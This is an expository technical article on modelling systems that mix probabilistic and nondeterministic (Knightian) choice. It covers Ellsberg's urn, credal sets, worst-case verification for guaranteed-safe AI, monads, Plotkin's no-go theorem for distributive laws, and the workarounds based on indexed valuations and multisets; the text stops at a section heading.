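# Combining nondeterminism and probability in imprecise world models

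## Chance, unknown choice and how uncertain steps compose

A probabilistic model assigns a number to each thing that may happen; for example, a sensor fails once in ten thousand readings, or a coin lands heads half the time. Often a modeller has such numbers for some parts of the world but not for others. Perhaps nobody knows how often drivers behave in some unusual way, or which of two processors will take the next step. Statisticians, economists and philosophers study such mixtures as *imprecise probability*, which uses a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. Computer scientists study systems that combine probabilistic choice with *nondeterministic choice*, a choice among alternatives that have no probabilities attached. The mathematics of the two fields overlaps heavily, and much of the difficulty in both comes from running one uncertain step after another.

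A *distribution*, here, gives each of finitely many outcomes a non-negative number, and the numbers add up to 1.

### Ellsberg's urn

The standard example comes from *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961). An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are green or blue in an undisclosed proportion (Ellsberg used black and yellow). Someone draws a ball at random. The probability of red is 1/3, while the probabilities of green and blue may each be anything from 0 to 2/3.

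The economist Frank Knight had drawn this line in 1921, between measurable "risk" and unmeasurable "uncertainty". A nondeterministic choice read as a draw with unknown probabilities is therefore called a *Knightian choice*. Knight thought, though, that a person who had to bet on an urn of undisclosed contents would in practice treat the chances as equal. Ellsberg disagreed and offered two pairs of bets. Many people would rather bet on red than on green, and would also rather bet on "green or blue" than on "red or blue". If r, g and b are the probabilities of the three colours, the first preference requires r > g and the second requires g + b > r + b, which means g > r, so no distribution satisfies both. Some people changed their answers once they saw the conflict, but a number of careful people did not. Ellsberg counted L. J. Savage among them, although the answers violate Savage's own axioms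 of rational choice.

How common the pattern is remains in dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) calls it a robust finding but cites experiments in which it was rarer, and also a rival explanation, that people suspect whoever offers the bet of having rigged it. A modeller can leave the psychology aside. Whatever bets people like, the information about the urn amounts to a set of distributions,

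{ (1/3, λ, 2/3 − λ) : 0 ≤ λ ≤ 2/3 },

with the probabilities in the order red, green, blue. If the corners of a triangle stand for certainty of each colour and the points inside for mixtures, this set is a line segment parallel to the green–blue edge.

Such a set is a *credal set*: a non-empty, closed, convex set of distributions, each regarded as possibly the true one. "Convex" means that the set contains every weighted average of its members. An urn with sixty undisclosed balls allows only 61 distributions, and the credal set adds their weighted averages. This doesn't change the bounds on an expected value, because the expected value under an average of two distributions lies between the values under each. "Closed" ensures that some member of the set attains each bound. The smallest and largest probabilities that members of the set give to an event are its *lower* and *upper probability*,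 which are 0 and 2/3 for green.

The set holds more information than these intervals, which, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns, only summarize it. In every member of the set, the probabilities of green and blue sum to 2/3, so "green or blue" has probability exactly 2/3. Someone who kept only the two intervals and added them would get the useless range from 0 to 4/3.

### Why a guarantee must cover every case

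*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proposes certifying an AI system with three components: a world model, a safety specification stated in terms of that model, and a verifier that proves how far the system meets the specification. The paper names handling both probabilistic and Knightian uncertainty as a key challenge. Suppose the verifier reports that harm has probability at most 1%. The verifier has no information about how the unknown choices will turn out, so the report is justified only if the bound holds for every possible outcome of those choices.

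In verification, a *scheduler* is a rule that settles a system's nondeterministic choices. It may use the system's history and its own randomness. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) states the usual requirement that a safety property be verified by computing the minimum or maximum of its probability over all schedulers and comparing the result with the bound. The worst case applies to choices the designer does not control, but when the nondeterminism is a set of options for the designer to pick from, the designer can look for the best scheduler.

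Replacing each unknown choice with a fair coin can make a system look more reliable than it is. *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2026) gives the example of a robot that has to advance two points in two moves, where each move succeeds with a probability somewhere between 0.6 and 0.9. The robot arrives with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 in the worst case and 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 in the best. If a fair coin chooses between the two extremes at each move, the success rate becomes 0.75 per move and the probability of arrival about 0.56. The coin-flip model therefore meets a requirement that the robot arrive at least half the time, even though the real robot's probability of arrival could be as low as 0.36.

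Some software also treats unknown choices as random. Statistical model checkers estimate a probability from many random simulations, and the simulator must resolve each nondeterministic choice it reaches. In *An efficient statistical model checker for nondeterminism and rare events*, Budde, D'Argenio and colleagues (2020) note that many of these tools, including those of Prism and Uppaal, choose at random, so the result lies at an unknown point between the minimum and maximum probabilities. D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling*, found that many tools still did this. Their method tries many schedulers, each encoded as a 32-bit integer that a hash function combines with the current state to select an action. This finds bad cases that random choice would average out, but D'Argenio and colleagues point out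 that it cannot rule out worse ones, because a finite sample of schedulers for a black-box model may always have missed the extreme one.

### Monads: a common form for uncertain steps

The robot's two moves were easy to combine by hand, but combining steps in general requires a rule, whose mathematical form is a *monad*. A monad T turns each set X of plain values into a set T(X) of uncertain values, and has two operations. The *unit* takes a plain value x to the member of T(X) that represents x with certainty. *Flattening* takes a member of T(T(X)), an uncertain value whose possible values are themselves uncertain, to a member of T(X).

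For known chance, T(X) is the set D(X) of distributions on X. The unit gives x probability 1. Flattening takes the weighted average. Suppose a fair coin decides which of two further lotteries to play, ½r + ½g or ½r + ½b, where ½r + ½g stands for red and green with probability ½ each. Flattening gives

½(½r + ½g) + ½(½r + ½b) = ½r + ¼g + ¼b.

For unknown choice, T(X) is the *powerset* P(X), restricted here to finite, non-empty subsets of X. A set lists the results that may occur, but not how likely they are. The unit maps x to {x}, and flattening takes the union of a set of sets, so { {r, g}, {r, b} } becomes {r, g, b}.

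An uncertain step from X to Y is a function f that takes each plain value in X to a member of T(Y). Two steps do not fit together directly, since the first returns an uncertain value and the second expects a plain one. *Kleisli composition* closes the gap. It applies the second step to every value the first may return, and then flattens. Take a first step that ends in heads or tails, and a second step f that is defined on both:

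- With distributions, let the first step be a fair coin, and let f(heads) = r and f(tails) = ⅓r + ⅔b. The composite is ½r + ½(⅓r + ⅔b) = ⅔r + ⅓b.
- With sets, let the first step be {heads, tails}, and let f(heads) = {r, g} and f(tails) = {r, b}. The composite is {r, g} ∪ {r, b} = {r, g, b}.

Write f* for the function from T(X) to T(Y) that applies f to each value and flattens, and η for the unit. Liell-Cock and Staton (2024), in *Compositional imprecise probability*, state the laws of a monad in this form:

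- f* ∘ η = f: starting from a certain value and running f is the same as running f.
- η* = id: following a step with one that does nothing changes nothing.
- g* ∘ f* = (g* ∘ f)*: in a chain of steps, it makes no difference which neighbouring pair one combines first.

The third law lets an engineer analyse a long model piece by piece. If a way of combining chance and unknown choice breaks this law, the answer depends on how the engineer groups the steps.

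Algebra offers a second description of both monads, in which the choice itself becomes an operation on results. Write x ⊕ y for an unknown choice between x and y. Three laws hold:

- x ⊕ (y ⊕ z) = (x ⊕ y) ⊕ z (associative)
- x ⊕ y = y ⊕ x (commutative)
- x ⊕ x = x (idempotent)

These laws let us reorder, rebracket and delete repetitions, so r ⊕ (g ⊕ r) equals r ⊕ g. Only which values appear in an expression matters, and these form a finite non-empty set. Mathematicians say that ⊕ with its three laws *presents* the powerset monad, meaning that every member of P(X) has an expression, and two expressions stand for the same member exactly when the laws prove them equal.

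For chance, write x +ₚ y for the choice of x with probability p and y with probability 1 − p, where p lies strictly between 0 and 1. The laws of a *convex algebra* are the same three in weighted form:

- x +ₚ x = x
- x +ₚ y = y +₁₋ₚ x
- (x +ₚ y) +_q z = x +_{pq} (y +_s z), where s = q(1 − p)/(1 − pq)

The last law only adjusts the weights when the brackets move. With p = q = ½, s is ⅓ and both sides equal ¼x + ¼y + ½z. The operations +ₚ with these laws present the distribution monad D.

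Each kind of uncertainty has its own monad and a short list of equations. Stacking the two constructions, so that the uncertain values are sets of distributions, does not by itself produce a monad. The usual way to combine monads requires a *distributive law*, a uniform way of swapping the two layers, and no such law exists for powerset and distributions.

### One coin and an unknown choice

In an example from Liell-Cock and Staton, a fair coin determines which colours are possible. The outcome is red or green if the coin lands heads, and red or blue if it lands tails. In both cases the choice between the two colours is unknown. Which distributions over red, green and blue are possible?

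Suppose first that one unknown choice serves both branches. Some mechanism says "red" or "not red", and the coin determines only whether "not red" means green or blue. Let t be the unknown probability of "red". The outcome then has the distribution

t·r + (1 − t)(½g + ½b).

As t runs from 0 to 1 this traces the segment from ½g + ½b to r. Green and blue are always equally likely.

Now suppose that each branch has an unknown choice of its own, with probability s of red on heads and t of red on tails. Red has probability (s + t)/2, green (1 − s)/2 and blue (1 − t)/2. Setting s and t to 0 or 1 gives four corners:

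| Choice on heads | Choice on tails | Distribution |
|---|---|---|
| red | red | r |
| green | red | ½r + ½g |
| red | blue | ½r + ½b |
| green | blue | ½g + ½b |

The possible distributions fill the quadrilateral with these corners. It contains the segment as a diagonal.

In both sets, the probability of red ranges over [0, 1] and the probabilities of green and blue over [0, ½], so the sets look the same one colour at a time. The difference can appear when a quantity depends on two colours. If green scores 10, blue −10 and red 0, the expected score is always 0 on the segment but ranges from −5 to 5 on the quadrilateral. Liell-Cock and Staton use this score to test a fast approximate method that bounds every probability by an interval. In the version with one shared choice, the method does not track the sharing, so it returns [−5, 5], which is correct but far too wide.

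If we replace the unknown choices with fair coin tosses, the result is ½r + ¼g + ¼b whether we use one shared toss or two separate ones, so the difference between the two cases disappears.

The description of the example does not settle whether the right set is the segment or the quadrilateral. Liell-Cock and Staton picture an unknown choice as a draw from an urn that holds balls marked "true" and "false" in unknown numbers. If someone draws the ball and then tosses the coin, there is one draw, and the segment is right. Neither event uses the other's result, so tossing the coin first should not change the set. Writing the draw into each branch, as "on heads, draw; on tails, draw", should not change it either, since only one branch will run. But a reader of this last version may well assume that each branch has a separate urn, which gives the quadrilateral. Liell-Cock and Staton address this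 by naming each unknown choice, so that the same name in two branches means the same urn.

In terms of schedulers, the puzzle is about which random outcomes the unknown choice can depend on. A manufacturing fault that predates the coin toss cannot depend on the result, but an opponent who sees the coin can choose green after heads and red after tails. This problem came up early in security research. In *Making Random Choices Invisible to the Scheduler*, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi (2007) observe that a scheduler that can see a protocol's secret random choices may reveal them through the order in which it runs the protocol's parts, and so defeat protocols that are obviously correct. They therefore restrict what the scheduler can see.

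The usual rule for composing steps with sets of distributions assumes the better-informed opponent. In *A Demonic Outcome Logic for Randomized Nondeterminism* (2024), the rule takes a distribution μ over intermediate states, separately picks for each state σ a distribution ν_σ from those the next step allows there, and forms the average Σ μ(σ)·ν_σ. With heads and tails as the intermediate states, this yields the quadrilateral, even if the modeller had a single urn in mind. For a safety claim this error is tolerable, because any bound that holds on the quadrilateral also holds on the segment inside it. The opposite mistake is dangerous, because a modeller who assumes one shared choice where the world has two will overlook ½r + ½g.

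### Sets of distributions and distributions over sets

The two layers can also go in the other order. A *set of distributions* describes a single result whose distribution is unknown, with several candidates. A *distribution over sets* describes a random collection of results. Liell-Cock and Staton place the first in imprecise probability and the second in fields such as probabilistic databases, where a query returns several records at once and chance affects which ones.

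Ellsberg's urn shows how far the readings can differ. Suppose a distribution over sets gives {red} probability 1/3 and {green, blue} probability 2/3. If the set is read as a random collection, it contains green with probability exactly 2/3. Describing the urn requires a further assumption, that a single colour is chosen from the set with unknown probability. Green can then have any probability from 0 to 2/3, which gives the credal set from the start of this section.

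The same conversion applies to the coin. Heads gives the set {r, g} and tails the set {r, b}, each with probability ½. Selecting one colour from each set in every possible way produces the four corners in the table, and so the quadrilateral. No distribution over sets of colours produces the segment. If some set with positive probability contains two colours, changing the selection can shift probability from one to the other while the third colour's share stays fixed, but along the segment all three shares change together. If every set contains just one colour, only a single distribution results. A random set followed by a free selection can therefore express an unknown choice made after the coin has fallen, but it cannot tie the choice on heads to the choice on tails.

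## Why no distributive law joins sets and distributions

For the coin, selecting one colour from each set in every possible way turned a distribution over sets into a set of distributions. A suitable rule of this type would combine the two layers into one monad. Suppose that each of two steps returns a set of distributions. Running one after the other gives a set of distributions over sets of distributions. These four layers alternate between sets and distributions, so no two adjacent layers are of the same kind and can be flattened. Swapping the middle two layers puts the sets next to each other and the distributions next to each other, and each monad's own rule can then flatten its pair. In 1969, the mathematician Jon Beck worked out which swaps give a flattening that obeys the monad laws.

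### Beck's four axioms

Let S and T be monads, and write ST(X) for S(T(X)). A *distributive law* consists of a function λ from ST(X) to TS(X) for every set X. These functions must be *natural*, which means that for every function f from X to Y, relabelling the elements of X with f and then applying λ gives the same result as applying λ and then relabelling. Because f may give two elements the same label, λ must respect merging as well as renaming.

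Beck's own example uses lists for S and formal sums with whole-number coefficients for T. A list of sums such as [a, b + c], written as a product, is a·(b + c). The law multiplies this out to ab + ac, a sum of lists. The name "distributive law" comes from this multiplying out.

Four axioms tie λ to the two monads. With η for a unit and μ for flattening, Zwart and Marsden (2018), in *Don't Try This at Home*, write them as equations, and each has a plain meaning for lists of sums:

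- λ ∘ η_S T = T η_S. A list with one item needs no multiplying out, so [b + c] goes to [b] + [c].
- λ ∘ S η_T = η_T S. If every sum in the list has a single term, then so does the result. The list [a, b] goes to the one product ab.
- λ ∘ μ_S T = T μ_S ∘ λS ∘ Sλ. For a list of lists of sums, one can join the lists and multiply out once, or multiply out in two stages and join the lists at the end.
- λ ∘ S μ_T = μ_T S ∘ Tλ ∘ λT. For a list of sums of sums, one can add up first and then multiply out, or multiply out in two stages and add up at the end.

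Beck proved that TS is then a monad. Its unit applies the units of S and T, and its flattening, μ_T μ_S ∘ TλS, swaps the middle two layers and then flattens each pair.

In the example, a member of TS(X) is a sum of lists, in other words a polynomial in which the order of multiplication matters. Flattening takes a polynomial whose variables are themselves polynomials. Take yz + y, where y = ab + c and z = a − b. The law multiplies out the list [y, z]:

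[ab, a] − [ab, b] + [c, a] − [c, b].

Joining the lists gives aba − abb + ca − cb, and adding the remaining y gives aba − abb + ca − cb + ab + c. The composite monad therefore flattens by ordinary substitution of polynomials. Its algebras are rings, the number systems with addition, subtraction and multiplication.

### Plotkin's argument

For sets of distributions, the law would have to go from D(P(X)) to P(D(X)), with D in the place of lists and P in the place of sums. There is an obvious candidate, because chance appears to distribute over unknown choice just as multiplication distributes over addition:

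(x ⊕ y) +ₚ z = (x +ₚ z) ⊕ (y +ₚ z).

Multiplying out ½{a, b} + ½{c, d} in this way gives four distributions: ½a + ½c, ½a + ½d, ½b + ½c and ½b + ½d. These are the corners that come from selecting one member of each set.

Zwart and Marsden caution that a valid equation of this form does not guarantee a distributive law, and here it fails to produce one. Suppose we merge a and c into x, and b and d into y. If we merge after applying the candidate, the four distributions become three: x, ½x + ½y and y. If we merge first, the original value becomes ½{x, y} + ½{x, y}, which is {x, y} with probability 1, and selecting from that single set gives only x and y. The results differ by ½x + ½y, so the candidate is not natural. Getting ½x + ½y requires a selection that depends on which set came up, and the distribution monad loses that information when the two sets become equal.

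A cleverer rule might get round this. Daniele Varacca and Glynn Winskel published an argument in 2006, which they credited to Gordon Plotkin, that no rule can. Their version used finite valuations, whose weights need not add up to 1, but the argument works for distributions too. It needs only naturality and the two unit axioms, which fix the answer in two easy cases:

- If the set is certain, only the unknown choice remains. The value {x, y} with probability 1 goes to the set {x, y}, where x and y now stand for the distributions that give them probability 1.
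- If every set has one member, only chance remains. The value ½{x} + ½{y} goes to {½x + ½y}.

Suppose a distributive law λ exists and sends ½{a, b} + ½{c, d} to a set of distributions K. Without assuming anything else about K, we can rule out λ by merging the four letters in three different ways.

1. Merge a with b as x, and c with d as y. The original value becomes ½{x} + ½{y}, which λ sends to {½x + ½y}. By naturality, the same merger must turn K into {½x + ½y}. So K has at least one member, and every member gives a and b a total probability of ½.
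2. Merge a with c as x, and b with d as y. The original value becomes {x, y} with probability 1, which λ sends to {x, y}. So every member of K gives a and c a total probability of 0 or 1.
3. Merge a with d as x, and b with c as y. The two sets become {x, y} and {y, x}, which are the same set, so again λ gives {x, y}. Every member of K therefore gives a and d a total probability of 0 or 1.

By the second merger, each member of K puts all its probability either on a and c or on b and d. By the first merger, each element of that pair has probability ½. Either pair contains exactly one of a and d, so a and d together have probability ½. By the third merger, this probability cannot be ½. So K has no members, which contradicts the earlier conclusion from the first merger that it has one.

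This argument uses neither of the flattening axioms, so relaxing them would not help. Any repair has to change one of the monads or give up naturality or a unit axiom.

### From one counterexample to a general theorem

Plotkin's argument uses only a few properties of sets and distributions. The first merger relies on {x, x} = {x}, and the second on ½A + ½A = A. The third also relies on {y, x} = {x, y}. In algebraic terms, the argument requires both kinds of choice to be idempotent and nondeterministic choice to be commutative. Zwart and Marsden turned this observation into a general test for monads presented by operations and equations.

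They use *composite theories*, a notion from Piróg and Staton (2017). A theory is a list of operations and equations. A composite of theory T after theory S contains the operations and equations of both, usually with further equations that connect them, and it must meet two conditions. First, every expression equals a *separated* one, which has only operations of T on the outside and only operations of S on the inside. Second, separated expressions are essentially unique. If two of them are equal and we replace equal inner expressions with the same variable, then T alone proves the resulting outer expressions equal. Rings satisfy both conditions because every expression equals a sum of products, and two such sums are equal only when the same products occur with the same coefficients. Composite theories correspond exactly to distributive laws, so proving that no composite theory exists also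 proves that no distributive law exists.

The general theorem appears in *No-Go Theorems for Distributive Laws* (2020), a later version of the same work. Let p be a binary expression in the theory meant for the outside, and v a binary expression in the theory meant for the inside. For sets of distributions, p(x, y) is x ⊕ y and v(x, y) is x +_½ y. No composite theory exists if the following conditions hold:

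- p(x, y) = p(y, x) and p(x, x) = x.
- v(x, x) = x.
- Every expression equal to p(x, y) contains no variables other than x and y.
- In the theory of v, every expression equal to the single variable x contains only x.
- Every expression equal to v(x, y) contains at least two variables.

The proof repeats Plotkin's mergers on the expression v(p(a, b), p(c, d)). If a composite theory existed, this would equal some separated expression with inner expressions w₁, …, wₙ. Merging a with c and b with d turns the whole into v(p(x, y), p(x, y)), which is p(x, y) because v is idempotent. By uniqueness, each wᵢ becomes x or y, so before the merger it contained letters only from {a, c} or only from {b, d}. Merging a with d and b with c gives the same result because p is commutative, so each wᵢ also contained letters only from {a, d} or only from {b, c}. Together, these restrictions leave each wᵢ with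 at most one letter. But merging a with b and c with d turns the whole into v(x, y), because p is idempotent. Some wᵢ must then become equal to v(x, y), which requires at least two letters and contradicts the previous restriction.

The three conditions about variables exclude theories in which variables can cancel. In a group, for instance, x + y − y equals x, so an expression equal to x may contain other variables. The laws for ⊕ and for +ₚ have the same variables on both sides, so any expression equal to x ⊕ y or to x +_½ y contains exactly x and y. Both operations are also commutative and idempotent, so each can take either role in the theorem. The theorem therefore rules out four swaps, and a version of Plotkin's test value shows the conflict in each.

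| Attempted swap | Test value | Merging a with b and c with d forces | The other two mergers force |
|---|---|---|---|
| D(P(X)) to P(D(X)) | ½{a, b} + ½{c, d} | each distribution gives {a, b} probability ½ | each distribution gives {a, c} and {a, d} probability 0 or 1 |
| P(D(X)) to D(P(X)) | {½a + ½b, ½c + ½d} | each possible set meets both {a, b} and {c, d} | each possible set has at most one member |
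| D(D(X)) to D(D(X)) | ½(½a + ½b) + ½(½c + ½d), not flattened | each inner distribution gives {a, b} probability ½ | each inner distribution gives {a, c} and {a, d} probability 0 or 1 |
| P(P(X)) to P(P(X)) | {{a, b}, {c, d}} | each inner set meets both {a, b} and {c, d} | each inner set has at most one member |

The second row shows that reversing the layers does not help. The last two rows are perhaps more surprising, because they involve only one kind of uncertainty. Two layers of distributions flatten to one, but no distributive law exchanges them.

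Idempotence is the most common obstacle, and a modeller can avoid this particular theorem by counting repetitions, so that x ⊕ x differs from x. This does not guarantee that a distributive law exists, because Zwart and Marsden have further theorems that do not follow Plotkin's pattern. One shows that no distributive law turns a set of multisets into a multiset of sets, where a multiset records how many times each value occurs. Another shows that lists have no distributive law over themselves, even though joining lists is neither idempotent nor commutative. This result answered an open question of Manes and Mulry. If the empty list is excluded, at least three different laws exist.

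### Formal proofs in type theory

Mistakes are common in this area. Zwart and Marsden cite several published laws for the powerset monad that later turned out to be wrong, and their theorem about theories with more than one constant showed that another law, involving lists and exceptions, was wrong too. Computer-checked proofs would be a natural safeguard, but so far they mainly cover laws that do exist.

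In *Distributive Laws of Monadic Containers*, Purdy and Damato (2025) study *containers*, which describe a data type by its possible shapes and the positions in each shape where data can go. A list's shape is its length, and its positions are the places in the list. They formalised most of their theory in Cubical Agda, a programming language that checks proofs. The formalised part includes their description of distributive laws for containers, several examples, and some proofs that a particular law is the only one possible. They also carry over Zwart and Marsden's theorem about constants, which implies that no law turns a list whose items may be errors into either a list or a single error, if there are at least two different errors. They prove the theorem on paper and do not mark it as formalised. Containers cannot express Plotkin's case, because their positions are distinguishable, while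 {x, y} and {y, x} are the same set.

Møgelberg and Zwart (2023), in *What Monads Can and Cannot Do With a Few Extra Pages*, come closer to sets and distributions. They combine each with the *delay monad*, which models programs that may run forever: a computation either has a result now or takes a step and continues. The question is whether one can move all the steps to the outside, so that a set of running computations becomes one computation that ends in a set. They prove that no distributive law does this for finite sets, and none does it for finite distributions. For sets, they first show that any such law would have to satisfy step(x) ∪ y = step(x ∪ y). Idempotence then gives

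step(x) = step(x) ∪ step(x) = step(x ∪ step(x)) = step(step(x ∪ x)) = step(step(x)),

so one step would equal two. For a version of the delay monad suited to recursive definitions, they show that any commutative and idempotent binary operation rules out a law. If one treats computations as equal when they differ only by a finite number of steps, many of the lost laws return, including the one for finite sets.

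Møgelberg and Zwart prove these impossibility results in type theory, but on paper. The accompanying code, *Agda files for LMCS paper* (2025), checks their claims about laws that exist and about combining delay with operations such as reading input and updating a stored state. So neither project machine-checks Plotkin's argument. This matters little, since the argument involves four letters and three mergers and anyone can check it by hand.

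### What the theorem excludes

A distributive law is enough to make the composite of two monads a monad. *Normalized Probabilistic Semantics is Not Associative* (2025) states that it is also necessary under mild conditions. Roughly, each original monad must sit inside the composite and keep its own unit and flattening there. Zwart and Marsden report a stronger result by Dahlqvist and Neves (2018), who proved that the composite of powerset and distributions carries no monad structure at all, even one that violates these conditions, so no definition of flattening will work for arbitrary sets of distributions.

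*The Only Distributive Law Over the Powerset Monad* (Goncharov, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) shows that if we ignore D's own unit and flattening, exactly one law for distributions satisfies naturality and the two axioms about the powerset monad. The result uses the full powerset, which includes infinite sets and the empty set. Given a distribution over sets, the law returns every distribution we can get by choosing a distribution on the members of each set and averaging these, weighted by the probabilities of the sets. For ½{r, g} + ½{r, b}, it gives the filled quadrilateral from the coin example.

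This result gives a second proof of Plotkin's conclusion for the full powerset. A true distributive law would satisfy the two powerset axioms, so it would have to be this one. But this law sends {x, y} with probability 1 to all the weighted averages of x and y, while the unit axiom for D requires only x and y. *Monotone weak distributive laws over the lifted powerset monad* (2025) belongs to research on weak distributive laws, which drop a unit axiom of this kind. Goncharov and colleagues also found that the powerset construction, without its monad structure, has exactly three distributive laws over the powerset monad, but none of them satisfies the axioms for both monad structures.

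The theorem rules out a monad whose values are arbitrary sets of distributions, but other monads can still combine chance and unknown choice. One such monad always exists. It is presented by the operations ⊕ and +ₚ, with the laws that each has separately and no law that connects them. Its values are nested expressions rather than sets of distributions. For example, the expression ½(r ⊕ g) + ½(r ⊕ b) does not simplify, and a model with many steps produces many alternating layers.

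Such nested expressions can still be used to calculate a worst case. Replacing each outcome by its score, each ⊕ by a minimum and each +ₚ by a weighted average gives the lowest expected score against an opponent who sees every earlier coin toss. With the scores from the coin example, 0 for red, 10 for green and −10 for blue, this is ½·min(0, 10) + ½·min(0, −10) = −5, the lower bound for the quadrilateral. But two nested expressions can have the same worst case for every assignment of scores and still count as different values, because no equation allows a probabilistic choice and an unknown choice to be reordered.

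## Keeping a distributive law by counting repetitions

Plotkin's argument requires both kinds of choice to be idempotent. If x +ₚ x differs from x, tossing a coin differs from not tossing it, even when both results lead to the same outcome. If x ⊕ x differs from x, offering an option twice differs from offering it once. Either change makes a distributive law possible, but the two laws nest nondeterminism and probability in opposite orders and suit different questions.

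### Finding the laws that fail

*Layer by Layer* (Dahlqvist, Parlant and Silva, 2017) gives a method for locating the obstacle. It starts with a monad for the outer layer and a list of operations and laws for the inner one, then extends each inner operation to outer values by running its arguments independently and combining every pair of results. With sets outside, for example, {x, y} +_½ {x, y} combines each member of the first set with each member of the second. The result is {x, ½x + ½y, y} rather than {x, y}, so x +_½ x = x fails. With distributions outside, ⊕ samples each argument independently and takes the union of the two samples. Applied to two copies of ½{r} + ½{g}, it gives ¼{r} + ½{r, g} + ¼{g}, so x ⊕ x = x fails.

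Counting how many times each variable occurs in a law is often enough to predict whether the law survives. Suppose that two independent steps can run in either order in the outer monad, as they can for sets alone and for distributions alone. Then a law survives if each variable occurs exactly once on each side, as in associativity and commutativity. A law that drops a variable, such as x · 0 = 0, needs an outer monad that is *affine*, meaning that a step can be deleted if its result is never used. A law that repeats a variable generally needs running a step once and copying its result to be the same as running it twice. Distributions lack this property because two tosses of a coin can differ, and sets lack it for a similar reason. *Preservation of Equations by Monoidal Monads* (Parlant, Rot and colleagues, 2020) proves that no algorithm can decide, for every monad and every law, whether the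 law survives.

The remedy is to delete the failing laws from the inner layer. The remaining laws present a weaker inner monad, and its composite with the outer one is again a monad. Dahlqvist and colleagues built a small language for network programs this way, starting with sequencing, then adding nondeterministic choice and finally probabilistic choice. To add the probabilistic layer, they had to drop x ⊕ x = x and p;(q ⊕ r) = (p;q) ⊕ (p;r), where the semicolon means "and then" and p occurs twice on the right.

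### Remembering both branches of a coin toss

With sets outside, the law to delete is x +ₚ x = x. Varacca and Winskel (2006), in *Distributing probability over non-determinism*, call the resulting values *indexed valuations*. An indexed valuation on X is a family of pairs (xᵢ, pᵢ), indexed by a finite set, where xᵢ is a member of X and pᵢ is its weight. The same member may appear under several indices. Two families are equal if renaming the indices turns one into the other, ignoring entries of weight 0. Varacca and Winskel allow any non-negative weights, but the weights in the examples below sum to 1.

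⟨½x, ½x⟩ represents a fair toss whose two results both lead to x. It has two entries, so it differs from ⟨1x⟩. Flattening multiplies the weights along each path and keeps every path as a separate entry. In his thesis, *Probability, Nondeterminism and Concurrency*, Varacca (2003) describes this as taking "more detailed account of where probabilistic choices are made".

The distributive law starts from a family of sets Sᵢ with weights pᵢ and picks one member for each index, in every possible way:

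(Sᵢ, pᵢ) ↦ { (h(i), pᵢ) : h(i) ∈ Sᵢ for every i }.

The function h depends on the index, so it can pick different members from two equal sets. Plotkin's test value now gives

⟨½{a, b}, ½{c, d}⟩ ↦ { ⟨½a, ½c⟩, ⟨½a, ½d⟩, ⟨½b, ½c⟩, ⟨½b, ½d⟩ }.

If we merge a with c as x, and b with d as y, the four results become three, namely ⟨½x, ½x⟩, ⟨½x, ½y⟩ and ⟨½y, ½y⟩. If we merge before applying the law, we get ⟨½{x, y}, ½{x, y}⟩, and the law then gives the same three results. Ordinary distributions combine the two equal sets into one entry, but here they remain separate entries. The unit axiom concerns a single entry of weight 1, so it doesn't apply, and there is no contradiction.

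Varacca and Winskel show the practical effect with three commands. *Toss* sets a variable to 0 or 1 with a fair coin, *reset* sets it to 0, and *choose* sets it to 0 or 1 by an unknown choice. Suppose first that we use ordinary distributions and pick one continuation for each state:

- If we combine *reset* with *choose* and then put *toss* in front, three distributions are possible: certainly 0, certainly 1, and an even chance of each.
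- If we combine *toss* with *reset*, the state is 0 with probability 1. Adding *choose* then gives only the two certain outcomes.

The answer depends on how the steps are grouped, which breaks the third monad law. With indexed valuations, *toss* followed by *reset* gives ⟨½·0, ½·0⟩. *Choose* can still treat the two entries differently, so both groupings give all three results.

The indices therefore stand for paths through a program. Varacca and Winskel prove that, for a simple language without loops, the indexed valuations in a program's meaning are exactly those that deterministic schedulers can produce. Such a scheduler's choices can depend on the whole history but are not random. Deterministic schedulers are enough to bound an expected value, because a randomized scheduler only averages over them.

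*A Separation Logic for Concurrent Randomized Programs* (2018) uses indexed valuations for verification, with a map that turns them back into ordinary distributions. Indexed valuations are awkward to handle, and *A Demonic Outcome Logic for Randomized Nondeterminism* notes the need to reason up to renaming of the indices. They also grow quickly. After ten coin tosses, an indexed valuation has 1,024 entries, even if the program records only whether the number of heads is odd.

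### Counting options

When distributions are on the outside, the law to delete is x ⊕ x = x, which turns sets into multisets. The distributive law then turns a multiset of distributions into a distribution over multisets by sampling every distribution once, independently, and counting the results. Researchers had known informally for some time that such a law exists, and Jacobs (2021) worked it out explicitly, in four equivalent forms, in *From Multisets over Distributions to Distributions over Multisets*.

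In his example, the multiset contains two copies of ω = ⅓a + ⅔b and one copy of ρ = ¾a + ¼b. Three samples produce one of four multisets:

| Result | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| a, a, a | ⅓·⅓·¾ | 1/12 |
| a, a, b | ⅓·⅓·¼ + 2·(⅓·⅔·¾) | 13/36 |
| a, b, b | 2·(⅓·⅔·¼) + ⅔·⅔·¾ | 4/9 |
| b, b, b | ⅔·⅔·¼ | 1/9 |

Kozen and Silva (2023), in *Multisets and Distributions*, derive the same law with less calculation. Sampling independently from each distribution in a list gives a distribution over lists, and this operation satisfies Beck's axioms. Forgetting the order then turns each sampled list into a multiset. Rearranging the original list does not change the resulting distribution over multisets, and every multiset comes from some list, so the axioms also hold for multisets.

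Ong and Kozen (2026), in *A Decision Procedure for Probabilistic Kleene Algebra with Angelic Nondeterminism*, found that this law is ordinary multiplying out. If ⊕ is multiplication and probabilistic choice is weighted addition, the example becomes

(⅓a + ⅔b)²(¾a + ¼b) = (1/12)a³ + (13/36)a²b + (4/9)ab² + (1/9)b³.

In this notation x ⊕ x is x², which differs from x, while ½x + ½x is still x. Unknown choice distributes over chance,

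x ⊕ (y +ₚ z) = (x ⊕ y) +ₚ (x ⊕ z),

whereas with indexed valuations chance distributes over unknown choice.

### Deciding whether two programs are equivalent

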